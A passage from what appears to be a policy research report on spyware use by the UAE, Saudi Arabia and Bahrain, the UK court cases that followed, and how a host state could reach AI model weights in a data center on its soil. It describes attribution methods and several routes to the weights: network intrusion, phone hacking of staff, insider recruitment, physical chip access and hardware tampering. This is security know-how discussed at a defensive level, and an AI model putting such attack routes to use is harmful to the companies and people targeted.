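The next major case grew out of a dispute with Qatar. In June 2017 the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar and demanded, among other things, that it shut down the Qatari news network Al Jazeera. In July and August 2020, government operators used Pegasus to hack 36 personal phones belonging to the network's journalists, producers, anchors and executives. They appear to have used a zero-click attack through iMessage that worked on the newest iPhone at the time.

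Citizen Lab linked the spying on 15 of the 36 phones to the UAE, with medium confidence. It found four separate groups of servers, which could belong to as many as four operators, and code-named the operator that spied on these 15 phones Sneaky Kestrel. Another operator, which it linked to Saudi Arabia, also with medium confidence, spied on 18 phones, including one of the same 15. Two operators that the researchers could not identify spied on the other four.

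Citizen Lab linked Sneaky Kestrel to the UAE because the operator's targets were mostly inside the country, and one of them had previously received Pegasus links that used the same web domain as the attack on Mansoor. The domain is evidence of a UAE link only if the UAE was behind the attack on Mansoor. Citizen Lab also considered whether the UAE ran the supposedly Saudi operator, but thought this less likely because the two operators shared only one known target and no servers. If the UAE did run both, it spied on 32 of the 36 phones.

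Citizen Lab's report includes no response from the UAE. In November 2019, according to the report, Turkey's national computer emergency team put web domains used by both operators on a public list of malicious sites, which Turkish internet providers generally block. The operators ignored or missed this warning and kept using some of the domains until August 2020.

Citizen Lab found that operators had also used Pegasus to hack the phone of Rania Dridi, a Tunisian-born British journalist at the London-based channel Al Araby TV, at least six times between October 2019 and July 2020. Over ten days in July 2020, the phone sent about 55 megabytes of data to servers that Citizen Lab attributed to Sneaky Kestrel. Citizen Lab had no network logs for the four infections in 2019, so the evidence of the UAE's involvement in those is weaker.

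Dridi is suing the UAE in London for misuse of private information, harassment and trespass to goods. She filed the claim in September 2023, according to *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk, 2026). Her lawyers, Leigh Day, announced in *High Court grants permission to British journalist* (2024) that the High Court had allowed her to serve the claim on the UAE because she had an arguable case. They described it as the first claim against the country over Pegasus.

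A Supreme Court ruling against Bahrain in July 2026 made it much harder for foreign states to claim immunity in such cases, but Dridi still has to prove her claim. Anstis and colleagues explain that a claimant must show personal injury or damage to property, and that the exposure of private information is not enough. Dridi will also have to show that the UAE operated the spyware. English civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so a medium-confidence attribution may be more useful to her than it sounds.

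### Princess Haya and her lawyers

An English court had already applied that standard to the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who is also the UAE's prime minister. His former wife, Princess Haya bint Al Hussein, left Dubai for England in 2019, and the two went to court over the welfare of their children. In May 2021 McFarlane, then head of the High Court's family division, found that someone had used Pegasus in July and August 2020 against the phones of Haya, two of her lawyers, her personal assistant and two members of her security staff. He concluded that agents of the sheikh, Dubai or the UAE had probably done this, with the sheikh's "express or implied authority".

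Bill Marczak, a Citizen Lab researcher, had been monitoring an Emirati activist's phones. When he looked for other victims in contact with the same Pegasus servers, he found the internet address of Haya's law firm. Her phone and the lawyers' phones contained oddly named programs that had tried to get into built-in apps such as mail. Logs from Haya's home network showed that 265 megabytes of data had once left her phone, enough for 24 hours of voice recordings or 500 photos. The judge found that the operators had hacked her phone and the two lawyers' phones, and had at least attempted to hack the other three.

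McFarlane, the judge, was wary of Marczak, who had spent years investigating Emirati spying and had helped Haya's team before he became a witness. The sheikh's lawyers questioned Marczak for more than six hours. His answers impressed McFarlane, who also had an independent expert, the Cambridge computer security professor Alastair Beresford. Beresford found no trace of Pegasus on his own, which shows that even a specialist can miss it. After studying Marczak's method and data, he agreed that the three main phones were infected.

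The other evidence came from NSO. On the night of August 5, 2020, a senior manager called Cherie Blair, a lawyer who advised the company, and asked her to warn Haya's lawyer that someone might have misused NSO's software. Blair later asked whether the client was the "big state" or the "little state". The manager said it was the little state, which Blair took to mean Dubai. NSO told the court that it had cut off the customer completely by December 7, 2020, but would not say who the customer was.

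The finding about who ordered the hacking rested much more on motive. Marczak had attributed it to the UAE with only medium confidence, and McFarlane did not rely on that opinion. He reasoned that nobody else had nearly as much interest in the case as the sheikh. An earlier judgment had also found that the sheikh used state forces in family matters, including to capture his daughter Latifa from a boat off India in 2018. Since NSO sells only to sovereign states, Dubai could not have been the customer, but the UAE could, and the sheikh headed its government. McFarlane acknowledged that the alternatives the defense suggested might have had some force if the law had required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

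Those alternatives changed from hearing to hearing and included Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The sheikh offered no evidence for any of them, and his lawyers would neither confirm nor deny that the UAE had a contract with NSO. When the court published the judgment in October 2021, he denied the allegations, saying "these matters concern State security", according to DW's *UK court rules Dubai ruler hacked ex-wife's phone* (2021). SBS's *Dubai’s Sheikh Mohammed ordered phones of ex-wife, lawyers to be hacked* (2021) reported that the Court of Appeal had agreed with the findings.

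NSO sells Pegasus for fighting serious crime and terrorism. In this case, if the judge was right, a member of the UAE's leadership used it to spy on the woman on the other side of a family lawsuit, including her confidential conversations with her lawyers. The risk from Emirati hacking therefore depends on what powerful individuals might want as well as on the country's interests.

### Downing Street and the Foreign Office

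In *UK Government Officials Infected with Pegasus*, Deibert (2022) disclosed that Citizen Lab had warned the British government about several suspected Pegasus infections in its networks during 2020 and 2021. He associated the suspected infection at the prime minister's office, 10 Downing Street, with an operator that Citizen Lab links to the UAE. He associated those at the Foreign Office with operators linked to the UAE, India, Cyprus and Jordan, but did not say how many of these infections were linked to the UAE.

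The evidence here is much weaker than in the other cases. Deibert's statement gives no technical details and no level of confidence. The Week's *Who hacked Downing Street?* cites a New Yorker article that dated the infection to July 7, 2020, and described tests on several phones, including Prime Minister Boris Johnson's. But the BBC's *No 10 network targeted with spyware, says group* reports that nobody could establish which device was infected or whether any data had left it. Citizen Lab therefore had no infected device to examine, unlike in the Al Jazeera case. Some later accounts leave out this uncertainty. The Munk School article, for example, states without qualification that an NSO client in the UAE infiltrated a device at Downing Street.

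Gizmodo, also summarizing the New Yorker, wrote that operators had hacked devices connected to the Foreign Office five times between July 2020 and June 2021. British officials confirmed to the magazine that both offices appeared to have been targets, but did not say whether NSO's software was involved. Deibert thought the Foreign Office devices might have been phones that staff used abroad with foreign SIM cards. If so, an operator might have seen only a local number, and could conceivably have hacked a British official without knowing it.

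Segal's *Cyber Week in Review* (2022) reported that the UAE declined to comment. NSO told the BBC that the allegations were false and could not involve its products "for technological and contractual reasons". The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus denies link to spyware infections inside UK government* (2022) reported that Cyprus "categorically" denied taking part. The British government said it did not routinely comment on security matters.

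The date gives the Downing Street report a little more support. NSO told the family court that it had found no sign of surveillance of Haya's lawyers before July 7, 2020, the day of the suspected infection at Downing Street. One of the attacks on Dridi's phone came five days later, and the Al Jazeera attacks took place in the same two months. McFarlane explained that such clusters occur because operators become very active when a new flaw in phones' defenses gives them an opportunity. An operator with a new way to hack iPhones that summer might have worked through a long list of targets, which could have included the prime minister's office. The dates make this plausible, but they don't prove that one operator was behind all the attacks.

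The UAE may also have had a wider interest in Britain. Journalists who studied a leaked list of phone numbers linked to NSO said it contained about 400 British numbers from 2017 to 2019, and alleged that the UAE was responsible for the largest share. NSO disputed their interpretation. A number's presence on the list does not show that anyone hacked the phone, so the list is at most evidence of interest.

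### The choice of targets

Most of the people whom Emirati operators are known or suspected to have targeted were critics of the government. These cases form the longest record and the clearest pattern, and the attacks on Mansoor alone spanned five years. But an AI company can learn only a limited amount from them, because a government that treats dissidents as enemies may still avoid offending its partners. Al Jazeera was a different kind of target because it belonged to a country with which the UAE was in open dispute.

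If Citizen Lab is right about Downing Street, an operator linked to the UAE was prepared to spy on the head of government of Britain, a close ally, and American companies could not assume that good relations with the UAE would protect them. Of these cases, this one matters most to American companies but has the weakest evidence. Even if proved, it would be political espionage, which allies sometimes practice on each other. It would not show that the UAE was willing to steal a partner's technology, and none of the targets in these cases was a technology company.

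## What have Saudi Arabia and Bahrain done, and what have courts found?

Saudi Arabia and Bahrain also bought Pegasus, and operators linked to their governments used it against critics at home. Operators linked to Saudi Arabia also used it against critics in Canada and Britain. In January 2026 an English court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to a satirist after finding it responsible for hacking his phones. The technical evidence in most of these cases comes from Citizen Lab, so the strength of the cases depends largely on how its researchers trace an infection to a government.

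### How researchers traced an infection to a student in Quebec

Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi activist known for a satirical YouTube show about the Saudi government, has lived in Canada since 2009 and received asylum there in 2014. Citizen Lab's *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018) concluded with high confidence that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected his iPhone with Pegasus. The researchers started with a list of servers rather than with his phone. Citizen Lab's *Hide and Seek* (2018) explains how they compiled that list.

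Infected phones regularly contact their operator's servers. Citizen Lab found 237 of these servers in 2016 through Stealth Falcon, which *Hide and Seek* identifies as DarkMatter. The servers were recognizable because they showed unwanted visitors the same fake web pages. NSO then removed the pages and made its servers close the connection to anyone without a valid link. Citizen Lab worked out a new "fingerprint" from how the servers set up encrypted connections and forwarded traffic, and found 1,091 matching servers between August 2016 and August 2018.

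Citizen Lab then used a technique it called Athena to sort most of the servers into 36 groups, one of which it named Kingdom. It treated each group as a single government customer, though it acknowledged that some might be demonstration or test systems. It kept the details of the fingerprints and of Athena secret because anyone who had them could generate a list of NSO's web domains. As a result, outsiders can't fully check a step that the rest of the attribution depends on.

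The researchers then looked for infected phones. When a phone needs to reach a web address, it sends a request to a server at its internet provider for the matching numerical address. The server often keeps the answer for a few minutes in case another customer needs it. An outsider can sometimes check whether an address is in this store, or cache, and if it is, one of the provider's customers has probably looked it up recently. Ordinary customers have no reason to look up a Pegasus server, so finding one in the cache suggests that someone on that network has an infected phone. The researchers sent their queries through about 38,000 machines around the world that forward lookups to providers.

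This method can produce false alarms, since a faulty server may store an address because a researcher asked about it. To measure the problem, Citizen Lab spent 24 hours asking about 50 web addresses containing random text that nobody else would look up. Any hit was therefore false, and the researchers tightened their rules until none remained. They also counted an infection only when a network's caches held both addresses that an operator's infected phones seemed to contact for instructions. They found suspected infections at 120 internet providers in 45 countries. Some of the countries may be wrong, because a phone using a VPN or a satellite link can appear to be somewhere else. The method also probably missed many infections.

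NSO called the list of countries inaccurate and said it did not sell to many of them. But Citizen Lab had listed where infected phones seemed to be, not which governments had bought the spyware. NSO also said that Pegasus was designed not to work in the United States. Citizen Lab replied that it had infected its own test phone there in 2016, using the link from Ahmed Mansoor's messages. Vice reported that the mobile security company Lookout could not confirm all 45 countries but had itself detected more than 100 Pegasus infections.

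One of Kingdom's suspected infections was in Quebec and looked like a single device moving between Vidéotron, a home internet provider, and RISQ, a network for the province's universities. The device moved in the evenings and during the summer, when most students are away. The researchers believed the operator was Saudi, so they contacted Saudis living in Quebec and looked for someone with a matching routine. The only match was Abdulaziz, who had Vidéotron at home and went to a regular evening activity in a university building with RISQ wifi. On two days, the times of his activity and his return home matched the device's movements.

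The researchers then searched his text messages and found a fake DHL delivery notice. It had arrived on a day when he had bought something on Amazon, and he remembered thinking it was about his order. The link used a domain that Citizen Lab had already connected with Pegasus. The message strongly supported the match because the researchers found it only after his movements had led them to him. The support would have been stronger if they had picked him out from all the students in Quebec, because a prominent Saudi dissident was already more likely than most people to have received such a link.

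Citizen Lab could not prove that Abdulaziz had clicked the link, and it had no forensic data from his phone that would prove an infection. It considered the possibility that he had received the link but the infected phone belonged to someone else. That person would have had to live in an area served by Vidéotron, about 20 minutes from a place on the university network, and go there at the same times on the same two evenings as Abdulaziz. NSO also limits how many phones a customer can infect at once, so the person would have had to be important enough to the operator to justify using a license. The researchers knew of nobody else who fit, so by elimination Abdulaziz is by far the most likely victim.

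Kingdom's other targets were evidence that it belonged to Saudi Arabia. They included Yahya Assiri, a Saudi dissident in London, and an Amnesty International employee who received a message about a protest at the Saudi embassy in Washington. Kingdom was also the only one of the 36 operators with suspected infections inside Saudi Arabia. Abdulaziz's nationality was weak evidence, because the researchers had gone looking for a Saudi.

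The Saudi authorities were meanwhile pressuring Abdulaziz in other ways. They threatened to jail one of his brothers if he kept tweeting, and in August 2018 they arrested two of his brothers and several of his friends.

### Al-Masarir's case against Saudi Arabia

Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who has lived in England since 2003, received three text messages on his two iPhones in June 2018. One was almost identical to the DHL notice that Abdulaziz received the same day. Bill Marczak, the Citizen Lab researcher who also testified in Princess Haya's case, examined the phones that December. All three messages contained links to Kingdom's servers. Neither phone could update its operating system, a known effect of some versions of Pegasus. Marczak's earlier cache probing had also shown that at least one device on BT's network contacted Kingdom's servers over several weeks that summer, when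 Al-Masarir's phones were using BT wifi. Because BT has millions of customers, the probing results would have been weak evidence without the messages.

Al-Masarir sued in 2019. Saudi Arabia at first fought the case, arguing that it was immune and that nobody had shown it was responsible. The ruling in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Knowles, 2022) records its lawyers' objections to the attribution. They suggested that several operators might have shared the websites in the messages. They pointed out that the operator Kingdom's web addresses had an Arab royal theme, but that the Middle East has eight Arab monarchies, by their count. They also said that two of Kingdom's six known targets might have interested other governments.

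They also mentioned Monarchy, the other operator that Citizen Lab had linked to Saudi Arabia, in connection with the Al Jazeera attacks. Marczak had accepted that Monarchy could plausibly belong to the UAE. He said he was more certain about Kingdom because all six of its known targets had clear Saudi connections, whereas he knew of only two Monarchy targets, and only one of them had such a connection. The researchers' "high confidence" about Kingdom is easier to believe because they were willing to say they had only "medium confidence" about Monarchy.

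Knowles thought some of the Saudi objections might be sound points for a trial, but Saudi Arabia had supported them only with statements from its solicitor, who was not a computer scientist. He accepted Marczak's evidence in full and found it more likely than not that Saudi Arabia was responsible. He also relied on motive, since he could think of no other state with any interest in hacking Al-Masarir.

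Saudi Arabia got permission to appeal on immunity, but it failed to deposit money to cover Al-Masarir's legal costs, so the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in late 2023. Saudi Arabia's lawyers withdrew that December. Since then it has filed no defense, paid none of the costs it owes and taken no part in the case.

Al-Masarir then asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when one side has no real prospect of winning. Saini (2026) granted it on January 26 in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. He found "a compelling basis" for concluding that someone had used Pegasus to take data from the phones and that Saudi Arabia or its agents had directed or authorized this. He awarded damages of £3,025,662.83. About £2.56 million of this was for future earnings, because discovering the hacking had led to severe depression and ended Al-Masarir's lucrative YouTube career.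 Another £100,000 was for the psychiatric injury itself. Anstis and colleagues describe the ruling as the first time such a case against a foreign state has succeeded on its substance in Britain.

The judges also held Saudi Arabia responsible for an assault on Al-Masarir in London in August 2018 and awarded him £500 for it. The evidence for this is weaker. Knowles watched video of the fight but could not see the earpiece one attacker was supposedly wearing, and he thought Al-Masarir had exaggerated the violence. Saudi Arabia said the two men were students who had happened to overhear him insulting the monarchy, but it gave contradictory accounts of how the embassy had learned of the incident. Knowles inferred state involvement partly from the hacking, since someone listening through Al-Masarir's phone could have followed his conversation. Any doubt about the hacking finding therefore also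 weakens the finding about the assault.

### The Bahraini activists

In Bahrain, researchers had more evidence that phones were infected but were sometimes less sure who had infected them. Citizen Lab's *From Pearl to Pegasus* (2021) identified nine Bahraini activists whose iPhones had been hacked with Pegasus between June 2020 and February 2021, though its own table dates two of the infections to before October 2019. Three of the activists belonged to Waad, a secular political society that the government had banned, three to the Bahrain Center for Human Rights, and one to Al Wefaq, the largest opposition society. The other two lived in exile in London.

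The researchers analyzed logs from the phones of Bahraini and other victims, which they had not been able to do for Abdulaziz. The logs showed the software that handles incoming images crashing as the attack arrived, followed by traces of the spyware running. For some activists, the researchers also set up a private network that recorded which servers a phone contacted. One member of Waad was hacked at least six times in under four months, mostly by a zero-click attack. When the member installed a new version of the operating system that blocked the attack, the operator switched to a fake DHL notice with a link.

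Citizen Lab attributed four of the nine cases with high confidence to an operator it called Lulu, which it linked to the Bahraini government. The spyware on those four phones connected to Lulu's servers, and Lulu seemed to spy only in Bahrain and Qatar. Citizen Lab could not say who had hacked the other five. Bahrain's government declined to comment, according to Globes.

The operator behind a hack can be hard to identify even when the motive seems obvious. Moosa Abd-Ali, one of the exiles in London, had protested outside the Bahraini embassy, and Bahrain had the clearest reason to spy on him. But Citizen Lab had never seen Bahrain succeed in using Pegasus on anyone outside Bahrain and Qatar. It suspected that another government had hacked him, and said that government might have passed the data to Bahrain.

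The hacking continued after earlier attacks became public. In 2020 a member of the Bahrain Center for Human Rights described an earlier Pegasus attack in an interview, and Lulu hacked the member's phone about six hours after it aired. Citizen Lab's *Pearl 2 Pegasus* (2022) found that operators had hacked three more people's phones in 2021. One belonged to the lawyer Mohammed Al-Tajer and was hacked on September 2, days after the report on the first nine victims came out. Ten years earlier, an operation linked to the Bahraini government had used FinFisher's spyware to hack and blackmail him.

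### Can victims sue a foreign government?

The most important court case against Bahrain concerns that older spyware. Saeed Shehabi, a Bahraini opposition leader, and Moosa Mohammed, a photographer and activist, both live in Britain. They allege that Bahraini agents infected their computers with FinFisher's FinSpy program from about September 2011. They say they learned of it in 2014, when WikiLeaks and the group Bahrain Watch published information about the spyware, and that the discovery caused them psychiatric injury. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that Bahrain denied hacking the laptops and said the two men had given no evidence of how the infection happened.

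British courts have not yet decided who is right. They first had to decide whether they could hear the case, because under the State Immunity Act of 1978 they generally can't judge foreign governments. The act makes an exception for personal injury and damage to physical property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain's agents were probably working from abroad, so the dispute was about where a person is acting when they hack a computer remotely.

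The Supreme Court ruled against Bahrain in July 2026 by three votes to two. In the leading judgment in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*, Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler (2026) assumed that the facts alleged by the two men were correct. On those facts, they held that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad was an act in Britain. A European treaty that Britain had signed before it passed the statute allows such claims only if the person responsible was in the country at the time. Parliament left that condition out of the statute, and the majority concluded that it had done so on purpose. The judges compared hacking to an explosion caused by a drone, which infringes a country's sovereignty just as much if the pilot is abroad.

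Two judges dissented in *Bahrain v Shehabi* (2026). According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Leggatt thought that people act where they are, even if the effects are felt elsewhere. On this view, an agent in Bahrain who types a command acts in Bahrain, and the camera switching on in London is an effect of that act. Lord Leggatt knew of no country whose practice supported a wider exception, and thought the majority had put Britain in breach of international law. Lord Burrows argued that the courts could and should read the statute consistently with the treaty.

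The case now goes back to the High Court, where Shehabi and Mohammed must prove that Bahrain hacked them and that the hacking caused their injuries. Other claims had been waiting for the ruling. Yusuf Al-Jamri, the second of the Bahraini exiles in London, is suing Bahrain over Pegasus, and Assiri is suing Saudi Arabia.

The ruling would be of little use to an AI company whose model weights were copied, because the loss would be mainly economic. Leggatt observed, as Anstis and colleagues note, that purely economic loss falls outside the exception. American law is even less favorable, because US courts have required the whole wrong to take place on US soil. A person hacked in the United States from the Gulf would therefore struggle to sue the government responsible.

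### How much a court finding adds

Unlike a research group, a court can put witnesses under oath, let the accused government's lawyers question them, and order both sides to hand over documents. In Haya's case, Marczak's evidence held up under questioning and an independent expert's review, which makes the court's finding considerably stronger than a Citizen Lab report alone.

The Al-Masarir judgments add less. Knowles heard objections from Saudi Arabia's lawyers but no expert who disagreed with Marczak. Saini had the same evidence about the hacking, and the only important change was that Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part. Saini said that a court in such cases still needs a sound factual basis and cannot simply accept the claimant's account, and he then reached his own view of the evidence. But Saudi Arabia's silence is only weak evidence of guilt, because a government may stay away from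 a foreign court to reject its authority or to keep intelligence work secret. Anstis and colleagues, two of whom work at Citizen Lab, acknowledge that nobody knows how such a claim would fare against a real defense.

The rulings are also less independent than they look, because Marczak was the main technical witness in both Haya's case and Al-Masarir's. He used the same server research to attribute the hacking of Al-Masarir and Abdulaziz to Kingdom. If Athena had wrongly combined two customers' servers into one group, the mistake would affect both attributions. Three judges have found him convincing, which is good evidence that he is careful and honest, but they did not repeat his measurements.

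A civil court's finding is not necessarily more certain than a researcher's, because a researcher who reports high confidence is usually claiming more than the civil standard of proof requires. When technical evidence about the operator is limited, judges tend to ask who benefited. Knowles did this explicitly, and McFarlane relied heavily on motive in Haya's case. Motive is reasonable evidence, but the same reasoning would have pointed to Bahrain in Abd-Ali's case, where Citizen Lab suspected someone else.

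The type of evidence matters more than whether a court has endorsed it. A phone's logs can establish that someone infected it, as they did for the nine Bahrainis, and network records can show which operator's servers it contacted. Linking that operator to a government is nearly always an inference from its targets, its web addresses and what the government is known to have bought. The inference is strong for the operators Kingdom and Lulu and weaker for Monarchy. *Bahrain v Shehabi* provides no evidence that Bahrain hacked dissidents in London, because the judges only assumed it had and the High Court has not yet heard the evidence.

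### What this says about the UAE

The Saudi and Bahraini cases are good evidence of how governments in the region use spyware. Both countries bought spyware from European companies before they turned to NSO, and in 2016 a company with links to the Saudi government bought a fifth of one supplier, Hacking Team. Both used spyware against peaceful critics, and the Saudi operator also targeted refugees in countries that had given them asylum. These cases would be a reason to expect similar conduct from the UAE even if it had no record of its own.

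The UAE's own record is much better evidence of what its government would do than the Saudi and Bahraini cases, which add little to it. The three governments have separate intelligence services, and Citizen Lab's 2018 map suggests that they behaved differently. Citizen Lab found suspected infections by Kingdom, the Saudi operator, in 12 countries, including Canada, France and Britain. Bahrain's operator appeared only in Bahrain and Qatar, and three other operators appeared only in the UAE. Anyone predicting Bahrain's behaviour from Saudi Arabia's would have expected far more spying abroad than Citizen Lab found. The comparison is rough because cache probing, the method used, misses some infections. Citizen Lab also could not say who ran another operator, which had suspected infections in the UAE, Britain, the United States and six other countries.

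The evidence would bear more directly on the UAE if the three governments had shared their tools or stolen data, and there are hints that they did. Marczak could not rule out that the UAE ran Monarchy, and an unidentified government may have hacked Abd-Ali for Bahrain's benefit. The UAE also sent Loujain Alhathloul to Saudi Arabia after DarkMatter allegedly hacked her phone. None of this proves that one government spied on another's behalf, though close cooperation would not be surprising among allies that share many enemies.

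Saudi Arabia is building its own AI data centers, and a company considering putting a model in one would have to take the Kingdom findings seriously as evidence about its host. But the identified Saudi and Bahraini victims were activists, journalists, lawyers or human rights workers, and none was a technology company.

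## How could a host state reach weights in a data center on its soil?

A host state can use every method open to a foreign spy agency, and some that no foreign agency has. It makes the law and commands the police, and in the UAE its national security adviser also controls the company that owns the data centers. The Gulf hacking cases mostly involved people's phones and computers. Stealing the weights of a leading AI model would also require getting terabytes of data out of a guarded system, which takes additional skills. The UAE has repeatedly shown some of the skills needed, but it has never publicly shown others.

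### RAND's scales for attackers and defenses

Much of the later work on this subject uses the scales in RAND (2024), a study of weight security. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from stealing passwords to supply chain attacks and bribery. They included most of these methods because they found evidence of their use, and a few because experts said that states had used them in secret or that attackers probably soon would.

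RAND sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC) by the resources they could put into a single operation. It matched these with five security levels (SL), so a system at SL3 should stop an attacker at OC3. The table summarizes the attacker definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full. Its figures are upper limits.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
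|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group or intelligence agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

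Attackers at OC4 and OC5 also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Those at OC5 have expertise years ahead of anything public and access they have developed over decades.

A system at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. The company keeps the weights on dedicated machines, lets staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. The company no longer trusts software at the critical points, so hardware enforces limits such as how fast data can leave. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND calls for two independent layers of security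 at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

The experts largely agreed about weak attackers but not about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an attacker at OC5. They also disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human spies, the areas where a host state has the most to gain.

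In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting them in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations on their own soil. The UAE fits this description, since Ahmed Mansoor and many others its operators targeted lived there.

### Intrusion over the network

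A network intruder gets in through a software flaw or a stolen login, then moves from machine to machine toward the weights. The UAE has a documented record of breaking into ordinary company systems this way. Project Raven's managers admitted that their team had used stolen logins to enter servers and computers run by at least two large American companies.

*CVE-2025-33053, Stealth Falcon and Horus* (2025), a report by the Israeli security firm Check Point Research, describes a more recent case, an attempted attack on a Turkish defense company in March 2025. The attackers disguised a file as a damage report on a telescopic mast. Opening it made a genuine Windows tool run their program, through a flaw that Microsoft fixed that June after Check Point reported it. The program looked for security products from 17 vendors and then installed a small spying tool, which did little more than examine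 the computer so that the attackers could decide whether it was worth risking their better tools on it. Those included a keystroke recorder and a program that steals logins from the server controlling access to a whole network.

Check Point attributed the attack to Stealth Falcon based on its methods, servers, code and choice of targets. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the group as having longstanding ties to the UAE, and Citizen Lab identified it as DarkMatter in 2018. If both attributions are right, the hackers had improved considerably since their clumsy attempt on a journalist in 2015. They still made mistakes, including a bug that made the new program try to shut down processes that didn't exist.

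An attack on a defense company is a more relevant precedent for an AI company than the hacking of an activist's phone. But the report describes only an attempt, and no public evidence shows that an Emirati operator has broken into a company's most heavily guarded systems. An intruder who reached the weights would still have to get the file out unnoticed. As the host, the UAE could also tap the network cables into the building, though encryption would limit what it learned.

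### Employees' phones and accounts

The UAE's record is strongest in phone hacking, including Project Raven's use of the Karma tool and years of Pegasus infections linked to Emirati operators. An engineer's phone may contain passwords, login codes and conversations about how the company protects a leading model's weights, even though the weights themselves aren't stored there.

Attackers elsewhere have used this route against companies that should have been difficult targets. RAND cites an operation that put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company, and the breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords. The LastPass attack began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

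A company can make stolen logins much less useful. RAND recommends physical security keys for sensitive work from SL2 upward and approval by several people from SL3. An attacker could still use an infected phone to record meetings and learn who has access to the weights, when they work and whether they have debts or secrets. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends banning unauthorized devices from the area around the weights.

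Hosting weights in the UAE adds little to the threat that Emirati spyware poses to a company's staff. Operators hacked Princess Haya's phone while she was in England, and they could do the same to an engineer in San Francisco. Keeping the weights out of the country would, however, leave attackers with fewer ways to use what they found on the phones.

### Recruited or pressured staff

RAND's list of human methods includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired by the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts ranked human spying as the most serious threat to research know-how. Human spying is probably less dominant as a threat to weights, because an engineer can explain a training method in conversation but cannot memorize terabytes of numbers. An insider could still copy the file, let someone into a room or weaken a security setting.

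The UAE has been good at hiring people, but the Americans in Project Raven knew they were working for a foreign government, which is different from secretly recruiting someone inside another company. Raven's managers came closer to that when they got CyberPoint employees to reveal protected information, even when some of them objected. The record therefore suggests that the UAE has the skill to recruit insiders, but it doesn't document a case of the secret recruitment an AI company would fear.

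Hosting the data center would make it much easier for a government to recruit or coerce the people who work there. It can offer a resident a job or threaten to expel or arrest them, and it has similar power over any relatives who live in the country. Besides the engineers who work with the model, a data center needs guards, electricians and cooling technicians, and at the UAE campus many of them would presumably work for G42 or its contractors. RAND's experts disagreed over how few people should have authorized access to the weights, with some arguing for a few dozen at most. That limit does not cover the people who maintain the building, who need to be escorted or kept away from the machines by locked doors.

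### Physical access to the machines

Someone standing beside a running machine could try to read the decrypted weights in the chips' memory, tap the links between chips or attach a device. Some tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of a computer, but getting data out of a well-protected AI chip is much more specialized work.

The main technical defense is confidential computing, in which the chip isolates the data it is working on from the rest of the machine. The chip can also send a remote owner proof of its hardware and the software it is running, and the owner can withhold the decryption keys until that proof arrives. Anthropic has published principles for using this technique to protect customers' data and the model's weights during inference. Confidential computing could help an American company keep its weights from whoever controls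 the building.

However, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, points out that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. It adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, so an attacker may be able to get in through that processor. The GB300 chips expected at Stargate UAE are Blackwell chips. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 experts on what AI security most needed. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, so they evidently did not think either problem was solved.

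RAND's list also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. A host state could send in soldiers without invading another country, but this would be a much worse way to steal weights than months of secret access. Everyone would know about it, and if the power went off, the chips would lose whatever was in their memory, leaving the soldiers with encrypted storage drives and no keys.

No public case shows the UAE attacking servers or AI chips in person. That is only weak evidence that it can't, because the victims might never find out. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

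### Tampering before installation

An attacker who gets to equipment before its owner does can hide a device or altered software inside it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone able to modify a chip during manufacture could install a back door that bypasses every other protection. The UAE does not make Nvidia's chips, so it would probably have to tamper with them after they arrived. Inspections and the cryptographic identity that a manufacturer can build into a chip make such tampering harder to hide.

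The building gives the host more opportunities to reach the weights, because the owner installs the power supply, cooling, cables, door locks and cameras before the tenant moves in. At SL3, RAND recommends that a company monitor and secure its full supply chain, including the air conditioners. On the UAE campus, that means checking the work of a company controlled by the host's national security adviser. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts considered hardware tampering much harder for weak attackers, because it requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence on site. The host has physical access and a long presence on site, regardless of its technical skill.

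There is no publicly known case of the UAE tampering with hardware. The closest case is the alleged spying through the messaging app ToTok, but people chose to install that app, so it is little evidence of whether Emirati agencies could alter a server without its owner noticing.

### Legal orders

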